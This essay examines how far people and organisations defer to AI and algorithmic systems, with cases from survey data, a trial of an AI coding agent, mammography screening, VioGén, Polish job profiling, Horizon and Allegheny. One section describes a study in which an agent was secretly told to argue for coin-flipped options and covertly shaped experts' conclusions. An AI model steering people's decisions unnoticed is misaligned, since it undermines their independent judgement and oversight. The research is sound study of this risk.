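The people who decide on forms, targets and mandates may trust AI more than the staff who have to follow them do. In August 2026, the research company Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who used AI at work and whose employers had at least 100 staff. Peck (2026) reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that 32.8 per cent of executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 34.8 per cent of managers below executive level and 16.3 per cent of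 staff who didn't manage others.

Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the survey report, suggests that executives are under pressure to answer many questions quickly. He also thinks AI is better at the summaries they want than at the specific problems their staff face. If so, executives could be right to trust AI for their own work but wrong to assume it works as well for everyone else. Age might also explain part of the gap, since the youngest workers in the survey were more sceptical (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*).

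The survey recorded what people said about their trust in AI. It didn't observe whether executives follow AI advice on important decisions, or whether those who trust AI more are more likely to make staff follow it.

Supervisors can also disapprove of employees who use AI. Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and his colleagues published six studies of this in *The Leadership Quarterly*. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the game they used. Workers wrote a social media post and reported how many minutes it had taken. Supervisors didn't see the post and learned only whether detection software had classified it as the worker's own writing, AI-generated or plagiarised. They then chose whether to rely on the reported time or pay to verify it.

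In the first study, with 392 full-time managers, the chance that a supervisor relied on the report was 68 per cent if the worker had written the post, 24 per cent if AI had, and 11 per cent if the post was plagiarised. The penalty for using AI remained when the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the worker seemed. Across the studies, supervisors who used AI themselves also penalised workers for using it, and the penalty didn't depend on how important the task was.

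The payments help to explain why the gap was so wide. Supervisors earned $1.50 for relying on an honest report, nothing for relying on an exaggerated one, and $1.00 for verifying. Those who cared only about the money should have relied on a report only if they believed it was at least two-thirds likely to be honest. A drop in that belief from 70 to 60 per cent would have changed their choice, so the fall in reliance from 68 to 24 per cent may overstate how much worse supervisors thought of the workers. They might also have reasoned that someone who gets a post from AI in seconds has more opportunity to exaggerate the time it took.

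These results are compatible with Charter's, because supervisors in the experiments were judging a person's honesty about time rather than the quality of the AI's work. An executive may think AI has better judgement than he does and still doubt an employee who claims to have spent an hour on something AI wrote.

The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments in which people who admitted using AI were trusted less, which gives staff a reason to hide their use. This might slow the spread of unchecked use, because colleagues can't copy a habit they don't know about, but the employer can't check it either. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, reports that Meyers and his colleagues worry about this kind of hidden use.

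In the Leadership Quarterly studies, supervisors penalised AI use even when the organisation allowed it, according to Blizovsky (2026) in the Hebrew-language magazine *Hayadan*. The penalty shrank until it was no longer statistically significant only when the organisation explicitly encouraged AI, and it may not have disappeared even then. Explicit encouragement could bring hidden use into the open. If Biswas's model is right, the effect on checking would then depend on what else becomes visible. Handlers who see colleagues using the assistant and reading the files may copy both habits, but if they see only the fast approvals, they may copy those.

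### Calling an agent an employee

Some companies go further and give an AI agent (software that can carry out tasks by itself) a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers. Of these, 23 per cent said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts, and about 31 per cent said its leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate.

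The researchers then used the document review to test whether the label matters. They gave managers identical drafts, but told some that the drafts came from an AI tool, others that they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest that they came from Alex, a human employee. Among the 813 managers in the final analysis, the label had no statistically significant effect on average.

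The "AI employee" label did affect managers whose own organisations already had AI agents on the organisation chart. Compared with the "tool" label, it lowered their review score from 0.44 to about 0.37, a drop of 16 per cent, and raised the share who asked for an additional review from 50 to 72 per cent. These managers also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system. The "human employee" label produced no comparable drop in their review quality.

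In an interview for Dunham's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (2026), Wiles explains the result using the example of a spreadsheet. Someone who finds an error in a spreadsheet thinks she made it. If everyone calls the spreadsheet Steve, she may start to think Steve made it. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes a real case from the research, in which a company named its agent Kevin and staff asked why Kevin had made a mistake. The company can't discipline Kevin, so only a person can take responsibility for the agent's work.

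The 16 per cent figure is tentative because it comes from a preliminary draft and applies to a small subgroup. If 23 per cent of the managers in the experiment had agents on their charts, the subgroup had about 190 people, or about 60 for each label. The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers in the "tool" group read that they had recently started using it, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. That longer time on the team might be a sensible reason to check its work less, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the human Alex had also been there for six months without the same effect.

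The extra requests for review are ambiguous too. Wiles thinks managers were passing the problem on. But the experiment paid managers to ask for a review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and fined them if they asked unnecessarily. Managers who knew they had reviewed the documents badly were therefore right to ask for help.

Other experts recommend treating agents more like employees. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) advises companies to give agents defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluations, with people responsible for oversight. This advice conflicts with the experiment less than it seems to. Matthew Kropp, one of Wiles's co-authors, told Fortune (2026) that companies can use agents if they define the agents' roles clearly and staff take responsibility for their own mistakes. Wiles also wants every agent to have a human owner who is accountable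 for what it does. The insurer could give its claims assistant a job description and annual performance reviews, but leave it off the organisation chart and put a manager's name on its work.

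## Whether experts keep their own judgement, and when deferring is right

Naming a manager as responsible for an AI agent's work helps only if the manager forms her own view of it. Experts should be best placed to do this. Many of the people who deferred to AI advisers in earlier experiments were students or members of the public answering questions they knew little about, whereas professionals have years of training to help them recognise a poor argument.

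### A trial with professional analysts

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect something has had. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for its members and had to decide whether to extend it to every farm or end it. Its board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent, but had not said how to measure productivity.

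The analysts had to make four decisions about method and then a recommendation. For each of these five choices, and without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the AI agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without misstating any data, and to change its position if the evidence clearly went against it.

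The table combines the options listed in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) with the results for each decision from a Chinese press report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Decision | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | All equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
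| How to compare farms | Changes before and after enrolment, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

Across the four decisions, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent argued for it than if it argued for the alternative (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 83 points). These are two measures of the same result. If 72 analysts in 100 take whichever option the agent favours and the other 28 would choose the same way regardless, about 14 of those 28 will match the agent by chance, which brings the total to 86.

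According to the German trade site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its preference first in 77 per cent of decisions, and in 39 per cent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Most of the analysts were therefore not abandoning an opinion. But in the 38 cases where an analyst expressed a preference first, analysts switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 per cent when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. When the agent argued for changing two of the plan's decisions, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

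The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54 per cent of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured discontinuing the service. The planned analysis put the effect at 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). By that stage, the estimate had largely determined whether the service met the board's threshold.

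But the estimate depended on the earlier decisions, each of which could move it by several percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service from the four coin flips about method alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The agent seems to have influenced the advice to the board mainly by affecting how the analysts measured the benefit.

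### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, the analysts answered a survey about why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at the conversation. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. But 77 per cent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two per cent considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, and nobody suspected that the agent's position was fixed in advance. Analysts who had followed the agent on every decision rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 for those who had departed from it at least once.

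The 77 and 15 per cent figures are weaker evidence of hidden influence than they seem. In the survey, analysts gave their reasons but were not asked where they had found them, and someone persuaded by a good argument will naturally repeat it. There are also only so many reasons to measure yield per hectare, so some overlap was likely. The coin flips are much better evidence, because analysts with the same data chose opposite methods depending on the flip and could justify either choice afterwards.

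People in other professions also seem to be poor judges of what has influenced them. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices that estate agents saw before valuing a house. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the false prices swayed them as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly said they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood.

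Another report on the trial, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), adds that neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. But with 50 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

### Influence without error

The researchers chose two methods, neither of them wrong, so the trial doesn't show that the analysts relied on the agent too much. An analyst who thought both methods were acceptable lost no accuracy by taking the agent's suggestion. Analysts might have resisted more if the agent had recommended a bad method, but the trial didn't test this.

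Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) shows that real authority over a piece of work can move to an AI agent without anyone making a mistake. It describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure. In the trial, the experts had the right to make that decision, but a coin flip usually determined it.

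Some features of the trial may have exaggerated the effect. It used only one task, with synthetic data and a fictional client. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, points out that the task was low-stakes and fairly neutral in its values, and suspects that people are harder to influence on matters they care about. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the usual protection against adjusting an analysis to suit the data. This can't easily explain an effect of 72 points, but it calls for more caution about the smaller results.

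The agent also had instructions to argue for one side, unlike an ordinary coding agent. But KIberblick reports that an agent without those instructions still chose the same five options in 91 per cent of test runs. In ordinary use, no coin flip would vary the options the agent favours, so most analysts would hear the case for the same ones.

### The argument for deferring

Following someone else's judgement can be rational. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of why in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he argued that an authority is normally justified if people are likely to act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. A handler at the hypothetical insurer has good reason to pay valid claims and refuse invalid ones. If she would do that more reliably by following the assistant, then by Raz's test following it would normally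 be justified.

Raz also held that an authority's instruction should replace some of a person's own reasons, not merely count as one more reason beside them. This can sound like an excuse not to think, but there is a simple arithmetical case for it. Suppose the assistant is right on 950 claims in 1,000, the handler working alone is right on 800, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| Who is right | Claims |
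|---|---|
| Both | 760 |
| Only the assistant | 190 |
| Only the handler | 40 |
| Neither | 10 |

The handler and the assistant disagree on 230 claims. If she follows her own opinion each time, she corrects 40 mistakes and introduces 190. When a question has two possible answers, whoever is right more often overall must also be right in more of the disagreements, because both score the same on the claims where they agree. This holds whether or not their mistakes are related. The handler should therefore override the assistant only if she can tell in which disagreements she is likely to be right.

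The handler can sometimes correct the assistant without reassessing every claim. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones, using the example of adding up about thirty numbers. If exactly one of them contains a fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, even if only slightly. But a total could be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they redid the sum. Raz thought that people could reject an authority's clear mistakes without going through all the reasons again, and so keep the benefit of following it. If 10 of the assistant's 40 correctable mistakes are clear, for example because it paid for a storm that happened before the policy began, the handler can correct those and leave the rest. Together they get 960 claims right, more than either would alone.

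Raz was writing mainly about law and government, but the limits of the argument also matter for AI. An authority has to serve the reasons that apply to the person following it, so an assistant tuned to keep payouts low would fail the test, however consistent it was. Raz also accepted that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding as well as possible.

Philosophers have applied a similar argument to belief. Lack and colleagues describe Linda Zagzebski's account of *epistemic authority*, which someone has when their word is a good reason to believe something. On one version, a person has this authority for you if you can rationally judge that they are more likely than you to reach the right answer. On a stricter version, their view replaces your own weighing of the evidence, much as in Raz's account, and patients often rely on doctors in this way.

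Lack and colleagues doubt that this extends easily to AI. They argue that people trust a clock or a calculator because of its design and calibration, without crediting it with expertise or responsibility. They accept that a generative AI tool can be a legitimate authority for a particular task if the user understands what it does and what it can't do. A researcher might reasonably use one to summarise articles she has already chosen, provided she checks the summary against the originals and doesn't assume the tool has found everything relevant.

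This advice about scope is sensible, but requiring people to understand the tool may be too much. Most patients couldn't explain how their doctor reaches a diagnosis, but their trust is reasonable because the doctor's training, experience and results support it. A sound track record could also justify trust in an AI tool that nobody fully understands, but only for the kinds of case that somebody had tested. Deference would therefore still need a limit on scope much like the one Lack and colleagues want.

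### Whether a person improves on the tool

If people could tell when to overrule an AI tool and when to defer to it, they would usually do better with the tool than either would alone. Vaccaro and colleagues, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), examined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was fairly small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. It appeared in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed signs of a gain.

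The average covers two opposite patterns. When people were better than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone, presumably because the people could recognise much of the AI's bad advice. Adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was the better of the two. The recruiters with the better AI in Dell'Acqua's experiment fit this second pattern, since the AI alone would have scored higher.

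The tools in that review are now old, but newer models haven't necessarily removed the problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76 per cent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The written cases helped the model because someone had already examined the patient and decided which details to record, which a doctor in a clinic has to do first.

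Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial also provided some evidence that AI help improves expert work. 新智元 reports that 50 analysts used the agent and 11 others chose to work without it, and that reviewers graded the work without knowing who had used the agent. Six of the 11 made a serious error of method or coding, compared with three of the 50. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

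A gap that wide would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the 11 analysts chose which group to be in, so they may already have been less skilled or less careful. With so few people, the 95 per cent interval for their error rate is also wide, from about 23 to 83 per cent. But if the agent accounts for even part of the difference, an employer that banned it to protect its analysts' independence could end up with more invalid analyses.

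Published expert work also contains many errors. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used AI to rerun the calculations behind articles in five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of 4,452 articles or their appendices (78 per cent). A discrepancy may be as minor as a rounding difference in an appendix, so this isn't the share of articles with wrong conclusions. But the result shows that AI can find many discrepancies in work that experts have already reviewed.

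### The Swedish mammography trial

Some of the best evidence for giving AI more responsibility comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and a single radiologist read most of them, while two read those with the highest scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

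| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had no more false alarms than the comparison group, and interim results had shown 44 per cent fewer readings. The hospitals had removed a human check from most mammograms and found more cancers.

Most of the rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent came from the extra cancers found at screening, which would have raised the figure to 78.4 per cent even if the number found between screenings had stayed at 93. Some of those extra cancers may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better sign of what screening missed. They were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial gives good evidence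 that the cheaper arrangement was no worse, and weaker evidence that it was better for the women.

The trial also tested the arrangement as a whole, with at least one radiologist seeing every image. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed.

A tool can also improve average performance while making the best people worse. Requarth describes an earlier study of 50 mammogram readers who used an older form of computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers with the software than without it. The group was small and today's software is much better, but Raz's test applies to each person separately. A tool that most radiologists should follow may still be worse than the best specialist on the hardest cases.

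### Shared errors and false agreement

Even if each person is right to follow a tool, an organisation can lose something when they all follow the same one. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Pörtner reports on 146 research teams that estimated the same causal effect. Their estimates centred on similar values but varied widely. The variation between teams was often about as large as the uncertainty from having only a sample of the data. If the two sources of uncertainty are equal and unrelated, the true margin of error is √2, or about 1.4, times the published one. An estimate of 5 per cent "plus or minus 2" should then be plus or minus 2.8.

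When teams disagree, readers can see that extra uncertainty. If all the teams used one agent that nearly always chose the same methods, they would get similar answers, and readers might take the agreement as confirmation. IT之家 reports that the trial's researchers worry about this kind of false consensus, including in research on AI safety.

Some of the variety among human teams comes from mistakes and isn't worth keeping. Pörtner found that giving teams a shared research design reduced their agreement, partly because some teams didn't follow it correctly. An agent that prevented those mistakes would make results more reliable, but it could also remove reasonable differences in method, and readers would see only that the results agreed.

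### Losing an independent check

The handler who is right on 800 claims in 1,000 shouldn't overrule an assistant that is right on 950, but she can still help catch its mistakes. Suppose she judges each claim without seeing the assistant's answer, and the insurer sends every disagreement to a supervisor who is always right. The supervisor reviews 230 claims and corrects 40 of the assistant's 50 mistakes, which raises the total from 950 to 990. If the handler follows the assistant instead, there are no disagreements to review and all 50 mistakes go through.

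The cost of the mistakes determines whether 40 corrections are worth 1,000 readings and 230 reviews. But the insurer would be wrong to let her follow the assistant and still count her approval as a second opinion. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues similarly conclude that organisations treat a signed recommendation as evidence of independent judgement, but that this evidence becomes weaker as experts work more closely with agents.

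Regular deference may also affect whether people can check an AI tool's work later. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 52 developers in which those with AI help scored lower on a comprehension test, except for those who used the AI for explanations instead of handing the work over to it. How people use a tool may therefore matter as much as how often they accept its answers.

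### Choices with no right answer

The case for deferring assumes that one judge can be better than another, but some questions have no correct answer against which to compare them. For example, a farming cooperative might weight every farm equally, which gives a small farm as much influence on the result as a large one, or weight farms by production, which favours its biggest members. An accuracy score can't settle this choice, because it depends on whose interests the cooperative wants to serve.

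An organisation could also use such choices to steer its staff. Lasser suggests that if an agent's instructions can shift experts' decisions this much, whoever writes them could change how a large organisation is run. At the insurer, a line telling the assistant to favour refusal in borderline cases might affect staff decisions more than a new policy would, and fewer people would notice it.

Such instructions don't always work as intended. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers asked two coding agents to choose, from several defensible analyses, the one that best supported a hypothesis. The instruction barely changed the range of either agent's estimates, but one agent drew different conclusions about the hypothesis, so a manager who compared only the estimates would have missed most of the effect.

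Leaving these choices to a human expert isn't ideal either. The analysts had no better claim than the agent to decide whose interests the cooperative should put first, and they could have chosen by habit or convenience. Turner wants analysts to be able to explain why a choice fits the question and how the alternative would change the conclusion. That would at least let the board see there was a choice to make.

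### When each side is right

The case for deferring to a tool is stronger when someone can establish the right answer and checks on similar cases show that the tool is right more often than the person who would otherwise decide. The tool's answers must also serve the aim that person is supposed to pursue. At the insurer, most routine water damage claims could meet these conditions. A handler should then depart from the assistant's answer if it contains a clear mistake or if she has information the assistant lacked, such as from a phone call with the claimant, but not because a claim feels wrong. If her hunches prove right more often than the assistant on some type of claim, she should follow them on that type.

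Experts should form their own judgement when the tool has no track record on similar cases, or when the organisation is relying on them for a second opinion. The insurer could get some of the benefit of an independent check by having handlers judge a random sample of claims without seeing the assistant's answer, and letting them follow it on the rest. This would help the insurer detect changes in the assistant's performance, although it would correct few individual mistakes.

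Whoever has formal authority over a value judgement needs to make it. Once the cooperative's board has defined productivity and decided how much each farm should count, an analyst can reasonably let the agent apply those decisions and do the calculations. Until then, she would do better to ask the board than to choose for it, with or without the agent's advice.

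## Organisations where a system's output became the decision

Experiments on AI advice often last an hour or less, and a wrong decision harms nobody. Police forces, job centres and courts have relied on computer output for years in decisions that affect people's safety, income and liberty. The best-documented systems are simpler than today's AI models, but their users, much like the hypothetical insurer's claims handlers, could either accept the output or go to the trouble of departing from it.

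### Domestic violence in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to judge how likely a woman who reports domestic violence is to suffer it again. An officer asks her questions and enters the answers, and the software produces a score. Police then choose protection measures to match the score. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that police check discreetly on women with the lowest scores from time to time, and may guard the homes of those with the highest. Prosecutors and judges also receive the score.

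The police train officers to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it. But officers accept it about 95 per cent of the time, according to officials cited in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). About 8 per cent of the women with a "negligible" score and 14 per cent of those with a "low" one reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom the system had assessed. The newspaper looked at a judicial review of 98 of these killings and found that 55 of the women had negligible or low scores.

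Whether that last figure shows the scores were worthless depends on how many women received low ones. If 90 per cent did, for example, the other 10 per cent would account for 43 of the 98 deaths, and a woman with a higher score would have been about seven times as likely to be killed as one with a low score. Police protection presumably also saved some of the women with high scores, which would make the system look less accurate than it was. Even so, 55 women were killed after receiving scores that called for little protection.

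AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* found almost nobody who thought things would be better without VioGén. It also reported that few officers had training in gender-based violence and that some relied blindly on the software. Some victims' organisations objected to any low score, because going to the police can itself provoke an abuser.

In January 2025, Spain's government announced a major overhaul of its domestic violence system (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The revised system, which is still in use, dropped the "negligible" level, so "low" is now the lowest score.

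### Unemployment in Poland

Polish job centres used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software gave every answer between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. Some questions that sounded open had a fixed list of answers. The question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22, according to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. About 2 per cent of people ended up in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

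The profile was officially advisory, and clerks could change it. They did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group.

Wrong profiles were hard to count because there was no agreed correct profile for each person. But AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to get the third profile, which reduced their chances of receiving help. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Many offices had a low opinion of profiling, so the clerks' low override rate is poor evidence that they trusted the output.

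The country's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal, mainly on the ground that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use. The tribunal agreed, and the government scrapped profiling in 2019. Because the challenge succeeded on procedure, the tribunal did not have to decide how well the profiles worked.

### Horizon and the courts

Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software for its branches, did not use AI. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible.

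Sub-postmasters could dispute the figures, and courts could reject them. But courts in England and Wales presume that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) explains. The law had in effect made the computer a default authority, because a sub-postmaster needed evidence of faults in software that she hadn't built and couldn't inspect. There is no override rate to report, because sub-postmasters could not override a balance.

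*Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) reports that a 1984 statute required prosecutors to show that a computer was operating correctly. Parliament repealed that rule with effect from 2000. It's hard to know how much the old rule would have helped defendants, since the Post Office could have called a witness who sincerely believed that Horizon worked.

Faults in Horizon led to more than 900 wrongful prosecutions, according to Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight*. Many sub-postmasters went to prison. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the software had caused false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing convictions in bulk.

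The Ministry of Justice opened a review of the presumption in January 2025, after the scandal. Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the ministry's concern that making prosecutors prove every device was working could slow cases down. That concern is reasonable for breathalysers and speed cameras, but weaker when the computer record is the whole case. The presumption was still in place when the House of Lords debated it in March 2026, and one peer called it an "absurdity" (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

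### Child welfare in Allegheny County

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, behaved differently. Since August 2016, the county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help call screeners decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. The tool uses county records to estimate the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years, and scores each report from 1 to 20.

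Screeners and their supervisors make the decision, but a score of 18 or more generally sets the default to "investigate", and a screener then needs a supervisor's approval to close the report. Supervisors overrode about a quarter of these defaults in one early analysis, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' (2024) review of research on the tool.

A software fault then created an unplanned test of whether staff could tell correct scores from incorrect ones. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the calculation could miss facts such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare services. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Most differences were small, but some were large.

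Screeners were good at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of reports for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent if it was not. More than half of the investigations where the score was too low led to the county providing services, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The investigators never saw any score, so these outcomes are fairly independent evidence that the screeners judged well.

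Staff were less good at spotting false alarms. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that the tool flagged as near-mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake. Some of these overrides may have had little to do with judgement, because the county investigates about as many reports as it has staff for.

The county fixed the fault and has updated the model several times. Outcomes seem to have improved after the county introduced the tool. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) looked at cases in which staff closed a report without investigation and a child went into foster care within six months. The rate of such mistakes fell by 22 per cent for reports about White children and 11 per cent for those about Black children. Investigations that substantiated no allegation fell by 18 per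 cent for both groups. The researchers describe the tool as still in use. Two of the three helped to develop it, which is a reason for some caution about the findings.

*The Devil is in the Details*, a critical audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), examines how design choices can act as policy decisions. Some screeners told researchers they felt pressure to follow the tool's score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

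### What Allegheny did differently

| System | What it took to depart from the output | How often people did | Other evidence they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | The officer's decision | About 5% of scores | An interview with the woman |
| Polish profiling | The clerk's decision | Under 1% of profiles | An interview, mostly with fixed answers |
| Horizon | Evidence that the computer was wrong | Unknown | The branch's own records |
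| Allegheny, high scores | A supervisor's approval | 25–34% of defaults | The call and the county's full records |

Allegheny made it harder to override a high score than Spain or Poland did, at least on paper, yet its staff overrode high scores far more often. So formal restrictions don't by themselves stop people from using their judgement. Overriding is probably much easier than the rules suggest when supervisors regularly approve it, and staff who expect blame for overriding may avoid it even without formal restrictions.

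De-Arteaga and colleagues think the main reason is that screeners could still hear the allegations and look up the records themselves. When the fault turned a family's history into zeros, the correct history was still in the county's system. Screeners could notice that a family had more problems than its score suggested without knowing that the software was broken. A sub-postmaster had her own branch records, but she couldn't see how Horizon had reached a different total.

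Screeners had also learned to do the job before the tool arrived. This advantage may not last, since people hired later have never worked without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior screeners sent more reports for investigation than junior ones did, given the same scores and similar families. This difference does not show that the senior screeners made better decisions.

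Allegheny's screeners corrected many scores even though, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, they never found out what happened to the families. They could presumably do this because they had independent evidence about each case. Feedback helps people learn when an adviser is wrong, but this popular explanation doesn't fit the screeners' corrections.

The comparison is limited because the four systems did different jobs in different countries, and no one has run the Polish system with Allegheny's access to records. Staff may also be more willing to override a forecast about a child's future than a calculated sum of money, because a forecast leaves more room for doubt.

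### AI companies and their own tools

Software developers now rely on AI for much of their work, and AI companies are among the heaviest users. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief on the company's stock-market filing. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models.

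A person who chooses the goal and can reject the result may control the outcome while doing only a small part of the work, so these figures don't measure Claude's share of authority. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, writes nearly all of those instructions but doesn't decide what software to build.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that, in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. But choices of method can carry authority too. In the trial with the farming cooperative, they largely determined what the analysts recommended.

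An AI's share of the code can also stay the same while authority shifts. Suppose Claude writes 90 of every 100 changes in each of two teams. One team reads every change and sends 15 back, while the other approves them all unread. Claude does the same share of the work in both, but in the second team it has nearly all the real authority over what goes into the product. To measure authority, a company would need to know who set the task, who could stop the result, and whether anyone reviewed it.

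Limited time restricts how closely people can check an AI system's output. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, said in January 2026 that AI had written all his code for over two months and that he had submitted 22 sets of changes in one day (Fortune, 2026). In an eight-hour day, that would leave an average of under 22 minutes per set to decide what to build, instruct the agent and check the result.

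### Twice the output, fewer human reviews

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before it is merged.

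By the tenth month, monthly pull requests per active developer had more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers can confidently link only part of this rise to individual developers' use of AI, which they estimate raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The changes also got larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of the company's code changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and it didn't rise among developers who adopted AI. But the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests.

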